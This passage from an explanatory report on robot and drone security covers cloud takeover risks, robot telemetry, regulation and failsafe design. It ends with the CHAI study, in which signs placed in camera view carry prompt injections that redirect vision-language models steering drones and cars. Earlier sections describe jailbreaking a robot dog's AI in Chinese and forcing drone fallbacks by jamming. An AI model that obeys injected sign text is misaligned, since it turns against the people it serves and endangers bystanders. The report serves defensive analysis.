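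Azdoufal said an attacker could make such changes to every Eiliko at once. He demonstrated them on one robot, with the reporter's cooperation, so the only evidence for the fleet-wide claim is his account of the access he had. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposed data, and no fix had been announced when TechSpot published its article on 17 October.

### When the maker can command every unit

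Correct permissions would have kept one Shark vacuum from commanding another, and one Yarbo customer from starting a stranger's mower. They would not have limited the makers' own servers, which pass orders to every robot. An intruder with a stolen password, a dishonest employee, or a government that compels the company to cooperate could use those servers to command all the robots. Each order would be properly authenticated and would come from a server the robot is set up to accept orders from.

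An attacker who breaks into a robot maker's cloud servers may gain control of every robot that is switched on, in every country at once, whereas a breach of a drone's telemetry link exposes only that drone, or at most the few in range. A household can't protect itself from a server breach with a stronger Wi-Fi password.

The harm an intruder can do depends on which commands the robot accepts from the cloud. An intruder can be a nuisance if a vacuum accepts only "start", "stop" and "return to dock", but can use any of the vacuum's hardware if it runs every cloud command with root access, as the Shark vacuums did.

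A robot could also verify that each movement command came from its owner. The owner's phone and the robot would agree on a key during setup, and the phone would sign each command, so the cloud service could deliver commands but not forge them. MAVLink's signatures protect a drone from a hijacked mobile base station in the same way. This would be less convenient for owners, who would have to repeat the setup at home whenever they got a new phone.

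Software updates are harder to protect, because only the maker can write them. The maker can sign updates with a key kept on a computer that isn't connected to the internet, and the robot can reject any update without that signature. Breaking into the cloud servers would then not be enough for an attacker to replace the robot's software. The owner still depends on whoever holds the signing key.

A clear advantage of central control is that makers can fix flaws quickly. SharkNinja closed its flaw for every customer with a change on its own servers, and Unitree blocked Laflamme's demonstrated attack in the same way. By contrast, the fire departments' hijackable police drones could not download updates at all. Removing the maker from the command channel entirely would therefore replace one risk with another. It seems better to let the maker send signed updates but require the owner's approval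 for live control.

### The data that Unitree's G1 sends

A robot can be connected to its maker without the owner's knowledge. Alias Robotics examined the network traffic of a G1 humanoid and found that it contacted servers in China every five minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China*. The data included battery status, joint forces, motion and sensor readings. The G1 started sending within seconds of being switched on, reconnected if interrupted, and did not notify users.

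Accounts differ on how revealing the data is. Help Net Security reports that captured samples contained microphone audio, video and location data. IEEE Spectrum says more cautiously that the stream could include sound, images and spatial data. Few owners would worry about sharing battery levels, but a regular video feed from inside a hospital or factory would be a serious leak.

Sending data out allows surveillance of the G1 but does not give anyone control of it. The robot also kept a live connection to another server that could carry messages both ways. It did not verify that server's certificate, so someone with access to the network might be able to pose as the server. Alias Robotics also ran an AI hacking tool on the robot's processor. The tool found ways to interfere with the software updates and prepared attacks, but the researchers stopped before carrying them out. These findings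 make it plausible, but do not prove, that an outsider could use the connection to send the robot commands.

Unitree's only public reply appears to be its statement of 29 September 2025. It mentions "network-related issues" in general terms, but the part IEEE Spectrum quoted doesn't explain what the G1 sends, to whom or why. The data may be for ordinary maintenance, since makers often collect battery and joint data to diagnose faults, but that would not explain why the company failed to tell its customers.

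### Ten weaknesses in one robot dog

In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) at Shandong University and City University of Hong Kong examined the whole Unitree Go2 robot, along with its phone app, cloud service and service ports. They found ten weaknesses, which they call the "Ten Sins", and most of these closely resemble weaknesses in other robots.

| Weakness in the Go2 | What an outsider gains | Similar fault elsewhere |
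|---|---|---|
| One encryption key for all robots | Can read and forge setup messages | Yarbo's shared cloud login |
| Same greeting at every setup | Can pose as the owner's app | Vision 60 commands that work when copied |
| Poorly protected Wi-Fi password | Can join the robot's network | Shark's readable Wi-Fi passwords |
| App that accepts any server certificate | Can read and change cloud traffic | G1's unverified connection |
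| Fixed factory password for remote login | Full control from the same network | Yarbo's shared root password |
| AI that refuses abusive requests in English but not in Chinese | Can make the robot insult people | None of the cases above |
| Phone app that forwards commands from other apps | Can steer the robot through a hostile app | Vision 60's open administration page |
| Weak proof of ownership | Can claim a new or reset robot | Unitree's missing check in UniBLEed |
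| Weak protection against removing the owner | Can lock the owner out | Vision 60 sessions that outsiders can seize |
| Unprotected service port | Can replace the robot's software by cable | Shark certificate copied by hand |

Such faults can combine to let a stranger claim a robot before its owner does. Unitree's cloud service treated whoever completed the Bluetooth setup as the owner and registered the robot to the first account that requested it. That rule is reasonable if only the owner can complete the setup, but every Go2 shared one key, so a stranger in range could complete it first. A stranger could likewise set the signing key on an unprotected PX4 drone before its operator does, because the drone accepts the first key anyone sends.

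Huang and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too much attention to tricking the AI models in robots and too little to the systems around those models. Their results support this, since nine of the ten weaknesses would exist in a robot with no AI model. The tenth, a language problem, also has the least evidence of physical danger. The researchers got the Go2 to produce insults and unsafe role-play in Chinese, and reasoned that a similar trick might affect movement in robots that closely link it to speech.

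They recommend storing a separate key in each robot's hardware and having the robot and the phone prove their identities to each other in a way that prevents replay attacks, much as programs do under SROS2. They also recommend isolating the parts that move the robot from the parts that interact with users.

One robot from one maker is a small sample. Mayoral Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers focus on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. A more expensive competitor's robots might have the same faults without anyone looking for them. But the matches in the table come from vacuums, mowers and a military robot dog built by other companies, so shared secrets and missing ownership checks are not unique to Unitree.

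### Signs of criminal use

Criminals are not known to have carried out any of the takeovers of ground robots described above. CISA knew of no attacks on Yarbo's mowers, INCIBE recorded none on the Vision 60, and Vacuum Wars found no public evidence of attacks on Shark's customers. But people outside the security profession have abused home robots. Malwarebytes recalls that outsiders could hijack Ecovacs vacuums to play obscene messages, and in 2024 owners in several US cities reported that strangers had done this.

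The lack of reports is only weak reassurance. A guard would not notice an intruder who quietly joins a Vision 60 session, and the owner of a hijacked vacuum might mistake its odd behaviour for a fault. Manufacturers see more of the traffic than anyone else but have little reason to announce what they find.

A case in Germany shows how hard it can be to tell whether a robot has been hijacked. In October 2026, police in Cologne were trying to find out who had given commands to a robot that reportedly harassed a 16-year-old girl at night (Antipov, 2026, *Робот домогался 16-летней девушки. В Германии полиция расследует необычный инцидент*). Nothing published so far shows that anyone hijacked the robot, and its own operator may have been in control. A record of the commands could help the police, but if several people share one login or key, the record won't show which of them gave the order.

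## How often are robot flaws repaired, and what must makers do by law?

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, which holds events at the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that about half of the database's records about robots (127 of 255) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the records about AI software.

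### What the database counts

The group's first analysis used data up to 16 November:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws of all kinds open to attack over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot flaws open to attack over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws with a confirmed fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws that could seriously affect physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

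The 79% figure includes AI software, so it is less informative about robots than it looks. If the 255 robot records are among the 1,134, at least 642 of the 897 concern something other than robots. The second row is better evidence because it covers only known robot flaws. For about two thirds of them, an attacker needs a network connection but nothing from the owner.

Only eight of the 1,134 flaws required physical access to the hardware to exploit. That seems low for machines with service ports and removable memory cards, and researchers may not bother to report such flaws.

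The count of fixes depends on what outsiders can confirm. The researcher who found the flaw behind the latest Bluetooth attack on Unitree's G1, for instance, has not yet tested the firmware that reportedly blocks it. AI software is often open source, so anyone can look up the corrected code, whereas a robot maker may repair a flaw without announcing it. But such repairs probably don't explain the whole gap. To match the 90% for AI software, makers would need to have quietly fixed about 100 of the 128 robot flaws that have no confirmed fix. Even when a fix is confirmed, owners may not have installed it.

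Each record also describes a flaw, not an attack. The group says it classed the 81 flaws as safety-related based on its own analysis of what could happen. Each record counts once, whether the flaw affects three laboratory prototypes or a million vacuums.

The records also depend on which robots researchers choose to examine, and Unitree's affordable models get much of the attention. A brand may have many records because its robots are badly made or just because they are studied more. Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019) had already argued in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* that the flaw databases of the time were biased and held too little information about robots.

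The database's makers have a commercial interest in the subject. According to the group's profile on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, its organisers are researchers from a laboratory at VicOne, the security company that helped build the database. The Robot Report's *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension* (2026) describes VicOne as a subsidiary of Trend Micro that sells security testing for robots. The database is open, so other researchers can at least check its counts.

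### Why repairs take so long

Updating a robot arm is riskier than updating a phone because a faulty update could injure someone. Before an arm works next to people, engineers check how fast it moves, how hard it can push and how quickly it stops, using a particular version of its software. If a patch affects those functions, they may have to repeat the checks, sometimes with an outside assessor, while the production line is stopped. A factory manager who has never heard of a real attack on such an arm may reasonably wait for the next planned shutdown, which could be months away.

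The patch also has to reach the robot. When a flaw is in the message layer under ROS 2, that layer's developers have to repair it first, then the robot's maker has to add the repair to its firmware and test it, and then the owner has to install it. If the maker has stopped supporting the model, the repair doesn't reach the robot. Some robots, like the police drones that Nils Rodday examined in 2016, can't receive updates.

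Automatic updates would install fixes without relying on the owner, but they must not restart a drone in flight or a robot arm that is holding something heavy.

Some makers don't answer. Unitree stopped replying to the researchers behind UniPwn, who then published their findings. Researchers often set a deadline to avoid an endless wait. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* gives makers 90 days for new vulnerabilities. A deadline puts pressure on the maker, but if it passes without a repair, owners are left with a flaw that anyone can read about. In the Shark case, the repair came months after the researcher's report but only a week after publication. The timing suggests that publicity helped, though the repair may already have been under way.

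Regulation can at least make a company easier to reach. KEENON Robotics, which makes service robots, wrote its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP)* (2026) to comply with Australian rules for smart devices. The company promises to acknowledge a vulnerability report within 48 hours, but commits only to working on the repair "in a timely manner".

Slow repairs will matter more as AI models get better at finding flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models, given a codebase and no hints, found 11 of 21 known past bugs that made software do the wrong thing without crashing. The missing ownership check in Unitree's cloud service was this kind of bug.

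### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to another device or a network. Makers have had to report attacks since 11 September 2026. The rules on design, repair and support apply from 11 December 2027.

A maker that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Its final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. These reports go through one online platform to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Markovic reported on 14 September that the platform was running (*ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026).

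A flaw counts as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission, according to the definition quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026). The researchers in the Unitree, Shark and Vision 60 cases were not malicious, so their discoveries alone would not have triggered this duty. The 2024 attacks in which people hijacked Ecovacs vacuums to play obscene messages would have met the definition if the rule had been in force and the attacks had involved a flaw in the product.

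Makers must also report severe incidents. This duty is broader because it also covers events that could weaken the protection of important functions or let malicious code run, even if they have not yet done so. A maker would probably have to report an intruder in the cloud service that controls its mowers, even if the intruder had not moved any mowers.

Under the Act, makers send the notifications to authorities, although Brombach describes them as public. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) mentions measures to keep them confidential. The maker must separately inform affected users, and the national team may do so if the maker is slow. Officials could soon know much more than the public about how often criminals take over robots.

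From December 2027, the Act also requires every maker to have a policy for handling reported flaws and a contact point that doesn't rely only on automated replies. This addresses researchers' complaints that makers don't respond to them. Makers must support a product for at least five years, unless people are expected to use it for less time, and tell buyers when support will end. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release.

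The technical requirements are in the European Union's *Annex I Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2024). They ask for a level of security appropriate to the product's risks, so makers and regulators will have plenty to argue about. Applied to the faults found in real robots, they look like this:

| Fault | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One key or password for every robot (Unitree, Yarbo) | Protection against unauthorised access | The method is up to the maker |
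| Cloud service that lets one customer command another's robot (Shark, Yarbo) | The same protection for any cloud service of the maker's that the robot needs to work | The maker's other computers |
| Unsigned commands accepted by default (PX4 drones, Vision 60) | A secure default setting, and protection of commands against tampering | Free software components, and robots built only for defence |
| No way to install a repair (the 2016 police drone) | Security updates throughout the support period | Whether the owner installs them |
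| False satellite positions | An assessment of the risk | No explicit duty to authenticate satellite signals |

The exemption for free software matters because PX4 and ROS 2 are both free. The Act doesn't treat a component that nobody charges for as a product on the market. The organisations that maintain such software have lighter duties and face no fines under the Act. A company that sells a drone with PX4 built in counts as the manufacturer and has to make the finished drone secure. PX4's developers give integrators similar advice, but under the Act an integrator who ignores it will be breaking the law.

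Connected toys are subject to a stricter check before sale. That should include talking robots like Eiliko.

The Act normally requires automatic security updates that users can opt out of, except in industrial settings where an update could interrupt operations. A robot vacuum should therefore install security updates automatically, while updates to a factory arm can still wait for a planned shutdown.

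The Act excludes aircraft certified under EU aviation law. Small drones usually fly without such a certificate, so most should be covered. It also excludes products made exclusively for defence, but a military robot dog would probably be covered if the same model is also sold to civilian security firms.

The Act's biggest gap is that its design requirements apply only to products that enter the market from 11 December 2027 or are substantially modified after that date. Makers must report exploited flaws in products they have already sold, but under the Act a mower sold in 2026 can keep its shared password for as long as it runs.

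### Machines that can injure people

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It requires makers to ensure that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, does not lead to a hazardous situation. They must also protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and design control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" by outsiders to create a hazard.

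The known case most clearly relevant to the new regulation is IOActive's attack on Universal Robots' arms, in which the researchers remotely switched off safety features. Under the regulation, a maker that let a remote intruder do this would struggle to argue that it had protected its safety software. Robot mowers also count as machinery, and being able to re-arm one after somebody has pressed the emergency stop is plainly a hazard.

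The regulation also requires machines to record interventions in their safety-critical software, which could help investigators after an accident. But the record does not have to include ordinary movement commands. If an attacker with a stolen login drove a robot into someone without tampering with the safety software, the record might contain nothing unusual.

The regulation offers little protection against intruders who spy through a robot's camera, because spying creates no physical hazard. It also excludes most household appliances, aircraft, and machines designed specially for the military or police. A robot vacuum that strangers can steer therefore falls mainly under the Cyber Resilience Act, while a robot mower falls under both laws.

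The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, predated most research on robot hacking. The 2025 edition, which has one part for robots and another for the installations around them, added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. Makers and integrators must assess the threats and deal with those that could endanger people. Anyone competently assessing the Universal Robots arms would have checked who could reach the safety settings over a network.

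The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. It doesn't cover drones, consumer robots or military machines, or attacks that cause no injury, such as making a robot arm weld every tenth joint badly. Its main advantage may be that factory safety engineers already use it, so cybersecurity becomes part of an inspection they already do.

### American rules for drone links

The United States has no general equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act. The FAA's main rule for most small commercial drones, Part 107, requires the pilot to check before take-off that the control link works. A link that accepts commands from anyone can pass this check, and all three hobby drones that the FTC examined in 2016 could have passed it.

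A separate rule, Remote ID, requires most drones to broadcast their identity and position, along with the position of the control station or the take-off point. This helps police find a pilot but doesn't authenticate the pilot's commands. After a hijacking, the broadcast might lead police to the legitimate operator instead of the hijacker.

In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio equipment, restricted approvals of new foreign-made drones on national security grounds. That may reduce the risk that a foreign maker, or its government, misuses a cloud service or an update, but it doesn't protect an American drone that runs PX4 with signing turned off.

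The FAA's proposed Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's sight, addresses the problem more directly. Its duty to protect networks could cover cases where a former employee's login still works, and its breach reports would give the FAA data it now mostly lacks. But securing an office network doesn't stop a stranger from transmitting straight to the aircraft, so protection against that attack depends largely on what the final rule, still under review in early December 2026, requires for the command link. Part 108 would also leave hobby drones, and commercial flights within the pilot's sight, under the existing rules.

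## What should a robot do when it loses contact or cannot trust its orders?

A robot that loses contact with its operator must fall back on some behaviour, even if it only continues its last order. The operator chooses this behaviour before the mission, usually to handle weak signals and broken sensors, but an attacker can also trigger it on purpose.

### The choices

PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* ranks a drone's possible responses from mildest to most severe: warning the operator, holding position, returning home, landing, stopping the motors and terminating the flight. Flight termination switches off the normal controllers and can release a parachute. If two problems call for different responses, PX4 takes the more severe one. Before most responses, the drone holds position for a few seconds so that the operator can notice and intervene.

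According to ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe*, the owner can set a copter to continue its mission, brake, land, fly straight home or retrace its path if it loses its pilot's radio signal.

Ground vehicles have an easier choice because a stopped rover can wait for hours, while a hovering drone is using up its battery. A ground vehicle running ArduPilot stops and holds by default when it loses track of its position (*EKF Failsafe*, ground-vehicle edition). The owner can choose whether it stops or returns after losing its radio link (*Failsafes*). Stopping can still be dangerous in some places, such as on a railway crossing.

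Some small drones have no fallback. In *Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks for Micro Aerial Drones* (2024), researchers disrupted the link to a Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone. It crashed during autonomous flight, and they blamed the lack of a safe mode. Under manual control, it kept following the last command it had received.

### Losing the link

Suppose the medicine drone runs PX4 and somebody jams its radio link halfway to Mill Lane. If a pilot is steering by hand, PX4 treats control as lost after half a second. This timeout is short because the drone keeps following the last stick position until it expires. The drone then returns home by default. PX4 waits ten seconds before treating a ground station link as lost, and its *Parameter Reference* for version 1.17 gives no default action after that. At Wing's cruising speed, a drone covers about 14 metres in half a second and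 290 metres in ten seconds.

Nobody steers the medicine drone by hand. If the firm has turned manual control off and left the other settings alone, the drone finishes its delivery despite the jamming. If the firm has set it to return instead, the drone hovers for five seconds, then heads home about 15 seconds after the jamming began.

ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* triggers by default after five seconds without contact from the ground station, but only if a station has connected at some point. When contact resumes, the drone stays in its fallback mode until the operator selects another. This prevents it from turning round in mid-air without a command, but a few seconds of jamming can end a delivery. A pilot who oversees 32 aircraft might have to recover many of them at once.

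According to the law firm Pillsbury, the FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would require drone operators to have procedures for lost links. A drone that suddenly turns back also affects other aircraft. Ryan reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

### Losing the position

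A drone can also lose its satellite signal while its command link still works. PX4 abandons its position estimate if useful measurements stop arriving for too long or if the estimated error grows too large. By default, a hovering drone accepts an estimate when the estimated error is below 5 metres and abandons it when the error exceeds 12.5 metres. The gap between these thresholds stops the drone from switching back and forth.

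In autonomous flight, PX4 then tries to return home, which requires a valid position on the map. If it can't, it tries to land, which requires only an estimate of its movement relative to the ground. A downward-facing camera can provide that estimate. Without one, the drone just descends. If it descends from 45 metres at one metre per second while the wind carries it sideways at three metres per second, it lands 135 metres away.

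ArduPilot checks whether a drone's sensors agree. If the position from the satellite receiver jumps but the motion sensors register no sudden acceleration, confidence in the drone's position falls. According to the copter edition of ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, the drone lands by default when two of its three confidence measures, for compass, position and velocity, stay bad for one second. In one recorded flight, interference, probably from a powerful radio tower, gave the receiver false positions and speeds, and the drone switched to landing. The owner can make this test less sensitive, but a drone with a bad position will then fly further before it reacts. A more sensitive test may make the drone land during a sharp turn.

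This test catches a position that conflicts with the drone's other measurements, but a spoofed position that fits them passes, so no fallback starts. Flying home wouldn't help either, because the drone would navigate using the false position.

Version 1.18 of PX4 can compare two satellite receivers on the same drone. If they disagree by more than 5 metres horizontally or 10 metres vertically, by default it only warns the operator. The comparison is good at finding a broken receiver but weaker against spoofing, since both receivers may pick up the same false signal.

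### Losing both

If a jammer blocks both the control link and satellite navigation, the drone can't find its way home, even if the firm set it to return when the link is lost. Both autopilots fall back on landing instead, and the employee can no longer steer the drone away from a busy road. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) warned that jamming satellite navigation could turn a return home into a crash or an unmanaged landing.

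ArduPilot's *Dead Reckoning Failsafe*, available since version 4.3 of its copter software, avoids some of this. The drone flies towards home without satellite navigation, estimating its movement from its other sensors and the wind it has measured. The position error grows with time. If the estimated speed is wrong by two metres per second, the drone is 60 metres off after half a minute. ArduPilot therefore makes the drone land after a set time, but even a short flight may take it out of the jammer's range.

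| Fallback | What it needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | A position on the map | The operator can't call the drone back |
| Hold | An estimate of its movement | The drone stays near the jammer until its battery runs low |
| Return | A position on the map and a stored home | Others can predict where it will go |
| Return by dead reckoning | Motion sensors, a compass and a wind estimate | The error grows every second |
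| Land | An estimate of its movement | The ground below may be a road or a river |
| Descend | Motion sensors and an estimate of height | The wind chooses the landing place |
| Stop the motors | Nothing | The drone falls |

None of these responses needs the radio link, but a robot must know its position to return or continue its mission, and most drones get their position from satellites. A firm that programs its robots to return when the link is lost should therefore test what happens when the satellite signal is also lost.

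### Orders that fail the check

An order with an invalid signature shouldn't trigger a fallback. If it did, a stranger could ground a drone by sending invalid orders. MAVLink's rule of discarding such messages is better, because the drone carries on as though nothing had arrived. For the same reason, only authenticated messages should count as contact with the operator. PX4's exemption for unsigned heartbeats seems to conflict with that principle.

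Damaged messages often result from weak reception. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* treats corrupted control information from the pilot's radio like a lost signal.

A thief with the right key can send orders that pass every check. A geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted area, may still limit where the drone goes. The PX4 autopilot software can make a drone hold, return or land when it crosses the boundary, whoever sent the order. The ordinary geofence acts only after the drone has crossed, so PX4's development version adds an inner boundary. The gap between the two should be at least the stopping distance, *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the drone's top speed and *a* its braking rate. At 12 metres per second with braking of 3 metres per second squared, that is 24 metres. The geofence doesn't help if the thief can also change its settings, or if the drone is using a false position.

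### Forcing a fallback

*Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* (2017) describes automatic fault handling as another way to attack a drone. If a drone hovers whenever it loses contact, a jammer can keep it in place, making it easier to capture or shoot down. The paper's more serious example is a military drone that destroys itself when it detects that an enemy has captured it. False sensor readings could trigger this while its owner still has the drone.

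Counter-drone researchers use the same predictability. *Distributed Estimation and Control for Jamming an Aerial Target With Multiple Agents* (2023) describes a team of drones that chases an intruder and jams it continuously. The researchers assume that an off-the-shelf drone will then abandon its mission, having confirmed in earlier experiments that jamming can make a drone land itself. This assumption would fail against a drone whose owner had set it to continue its mission when jammed.

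A jammer controls only when a drone's fallback starts, but if the fallback is to land immediately, the jammer can bring the drone down at any point along its route by choosing when to jam its signal. That may be enough control for someone who wants to steal the parcel.

The settings in PX4 and ArduPilot offer partial remedies. A longer wait before the drone reacts to a lost link keeps a brief interruption from ending the flight, and PX4 suggests one for long-range flights. A second link over a different network forces an attacker to block both. The firm can also prepare several landing sites so that the drone doesn't have to land directly below its current position. Telling the drone to carry on when it loses contact gives a jammer the least influence, but the employee then can't call it back if an ambulance helicopter approaches.

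For a short delivery over houses, finishing the flight or diverting to a prepared site seems better than landing on the spot. Landing at once makes more sense over empty farmland, or for a drone that can no longer tell where it is. Irreversible actions should require evidence from more than one sensor. PX4 turns off flight termination for detected failures by default, so an owner who wants it has to decide that the risk is worth taking.

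### The emergency stop

Authentication works well for most commands, but it causes problems for emergency stops. If a robot obeys a stop from anyone, anyone can disable it, as with the Vision 60's exposed stop. If it obeys only signed stops, a bystander or an operator who has lost the key can't halt it, even when it is crushing someone's hand.

The stop may be genuine or false, and the robot may obey or ignore it:

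| Stop | Vacuum | Drone in flight | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, obeyed | The floor stays dirty | The drone lands early, or falls if the stop cuts its motors | The robot halts, or falls if the stop cuts its power |
| Genuine, ignored | The vacuum chews up a cable until someone lifts it | The drone keeps flying towards the helicopter | The robot keeps pressing on a trapped person |
| False, obeyed | The floor stays dirty | The customer gets no medicine, and a falling drone could kill someone | Work stops, and a falling robot could injure someone |
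| False, ignored | No cost | No cost | No cost |

A vacuum should obey almost any stop, since a false one does so little harm. For the other machines, the answer depends on the probability *p* that the stop is genuine. Let *M* be the harm from ignoring a genuine stop and *F* the extra harm from obeying a false one. Obeying is better on average when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If ignoring a genuine stop does 100 times as much harm as obeying a false one, the robot should obey even if only one stop in 100 is genuine.

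This calculation works for accidents but is less reliable for attacks. An attacker who learns that a robot obeys unsigned stops can send as many as they like, which drives *p* down. It is safer to reduce *F* by making the stop gentle. A drone that responds to an unsigned stop by flying to a prepared landing site loses a delivery, but one that cuts its motors may hit a pedestrian.

Stopping and restarting should also need different permissions. Anyone beside a mower should be able to stop it, but only the operator should be able to restart it. Yarbo's mowers did not work this way. The firm could also give its staff a separate key that authorises only remote stops. The pharmacy's clerk could then halt the drone but not send it anywhere, and a thief who stole the clerk's key could only halt it.

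### Buttons, wires and radios

Anyone within reach of a stop button on the robot's body can press it without a password, and a remote attacker can't press it at all. The button should interrupt the motors through its own circuit, because an attacker who has hijacked the main computer can ignore a stop request sent there. The button is useless on a drone 45 metres up, and reaching for it on a flailing humanoid could be as dangerous as leaving the robot alone.

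A wired stop button lets a person stop a robot from a safe distance. In a common arrangement, a current runs through the button and its cable, and the robot can move only while the current flows, so cutting the cable also stops the robot. This suits a robot arm bolted to the floor, whose cable can run to a wall or a doorway, but it isn't practical for a delivery robot that travels along streets.

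A radio stop button can reach a moving robot, but its designer has to decide what the robot does when the signal is lost. If the button sends a "stop" message, a jammer can block it. If the transmitter instead sends a steady stream of "you may move" messages, and pressing the button ends the stream, the robot stops whenever the messages no longer arrive. Signing the messages keeps an outsider from forging permission to move, but a jammer can still stop the robot by blocking them.

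The designer of a radio stop therefore has to accept some risk of either missed stops or forced ones. On a warehouse cart, forced stops are usually the better risk. A drone needs a fallback for when it loses contact, whether that is landing, returning or carrying on. Many ground robots would probably do best with both a signed radio stop for the operator and an unsigned button on the body for everyone else.

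### Why cutting power can be dangerous

Engineers distinguish between cutting a machine's power at once and bringing it to a stop first. Either is safe for a robot vacuum, but a drone needs power to stay up, so PX4's documentation warns that its kill switch makes a flying vehicle start to fall.

PX4 restarts the motors if the pilot reverses the switch within five seconds. But ignoring air resistance, a drone falling from 150 feet (46 metres) hits the ground after about three seconds, at about 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour). An aircraft as heavy as Wing's would hit with about 2,400 joules of energy. The five-second window may therefore help a pilot who hits the switch by accident at high altitude, but not on a typical delivery.

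A parachute makes it safer to cut a drone's power. PX4 can release one during flight termination, and it accepts a trigger from a separate device that detects failures. The parachute needs enough height to open, and the drone still lands wherever the wind takes it.

A walking robot also needs power to stay upright. If its joints lock, it may topple like a rigid pole, and the top of a 1.5-metre pole hits the ground at about 6.6 metres per second. If its joints go limp, it crumples instead, which may be gentler but still drops its weight on anyone underneath. A robot dog can usually lie down before its power goes off. A humanoid might crouch or sit, but not if it is on a staircase or carrying one end of a sofa.

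A controlled stop also depends on software, which has to keep the robot balanced while it lowers itself. If an intruder has hijacked that software, cutting the power may be the only way left to stop the robot, even though it will fall. One answer is a simple, separate controller that an intruder can't alter and whose only job is to bring the robot safely to rest.

### A standard for balancing robots

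Existing safety standards give little guidance on how robots that actively balance should stop. In its proposal for a new standard, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) explained that its standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites.

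The new standard, ISO 25785-1, applies to industrial robots on legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review by national standards bodies. A second part will cover installing the robots in workplaces.

Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* reports that work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so it should appear around mid-2028. Novanta sells robot components and belongs to the working group.

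The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to apply about a year and a half before that, so makers of balancing robots will have to satisfy it without a finished standard to guide them. Europe plans to adopt ISO 25785-1. On 9 January 2026, Serbia's standards institute approved a project to adopt the European version, and the project's record, ISS's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1* (2026), lists the regulation as related law. The EU has not yet cited the standard in its Official Journal, a step that would let makers use it to show that they comply.

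The scope leaves out many of the robots in the cases so far. It excludes drones, military and household robots, and any robot whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. It also covers only workplaces that keep the public out or restrict their access. It would cover a humanoid in a car factory but not the same model in a customer's kitchen.

According to ISO's public summary, the standard covers hazards from misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee. The summary doesn't specify how a robot should stop, or whether a false stop command from a stranger counts as foreseeable misuse.

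## Do learned controllers give hijackers new ways in?

Most of the takeovers described so far worked because a robot did not properly check who had sent an order or whether that sender was allowed to give it. Makers know how to fix both faults, by having every radio link, setup interface and cloud service authenticate every message and by giving each sender only the permissions the job requires. If an outsider can still direct the robot after these fixes, its learned controller may have given them a new way in.

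The outsider would have few options left against a drone with a hand-written controller like PX4's, except to feed it false measurements such as spoofed satellite positions. A learned controller might also act on words it reads or hears, misjudge a picture that contains no words, or carry hidden behaviour that somebody trained into it before delivery.

An attack of this kind that only makes a robot drop things is closer to jamming than to a takeover. Learned controllers also make many mistakes when nobody is attacking them, so an attacker's success rate means little without the error rate of an undisturbed robot for comparison.

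### Misleading signs

Suppose the medicine drone uses a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and produces text, to choose where to put down its parcel. The order to fly to 14 Mill Lane is genuine, and the camera works. But a neighbour has put up a sign, and the model processes the words on it together with its own instructions. If the model treats those words as an instruction, the neighbour has carried out a prompt injection.

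In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested such signs on two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5. The models did three jobs: choosing a roof for a drone's emergency landing, choosing a car's next action, and helping a drone find a police car.

The attacker in this study never touches the robot or its network. They need to know the robot's task and the standing instructions its maker gave the model, try out signs on the same model beforehand, and put the sign where the robot's camera will see it. They don't need to see the model's inner workings.

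The researchers prepared their signs with one set of pictures and tested them on another. For the new pictures, the models gave the answer the attacker wanted this often:

| Task | Model | Without a sign | With a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 71.4% |
| Landing | InternVL2.5 | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Driving | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Finding a police car | GPT-4o | 0% | 91.0% |
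| Finding a police car | InternVL2.5 | 15.0% | 66.5% |

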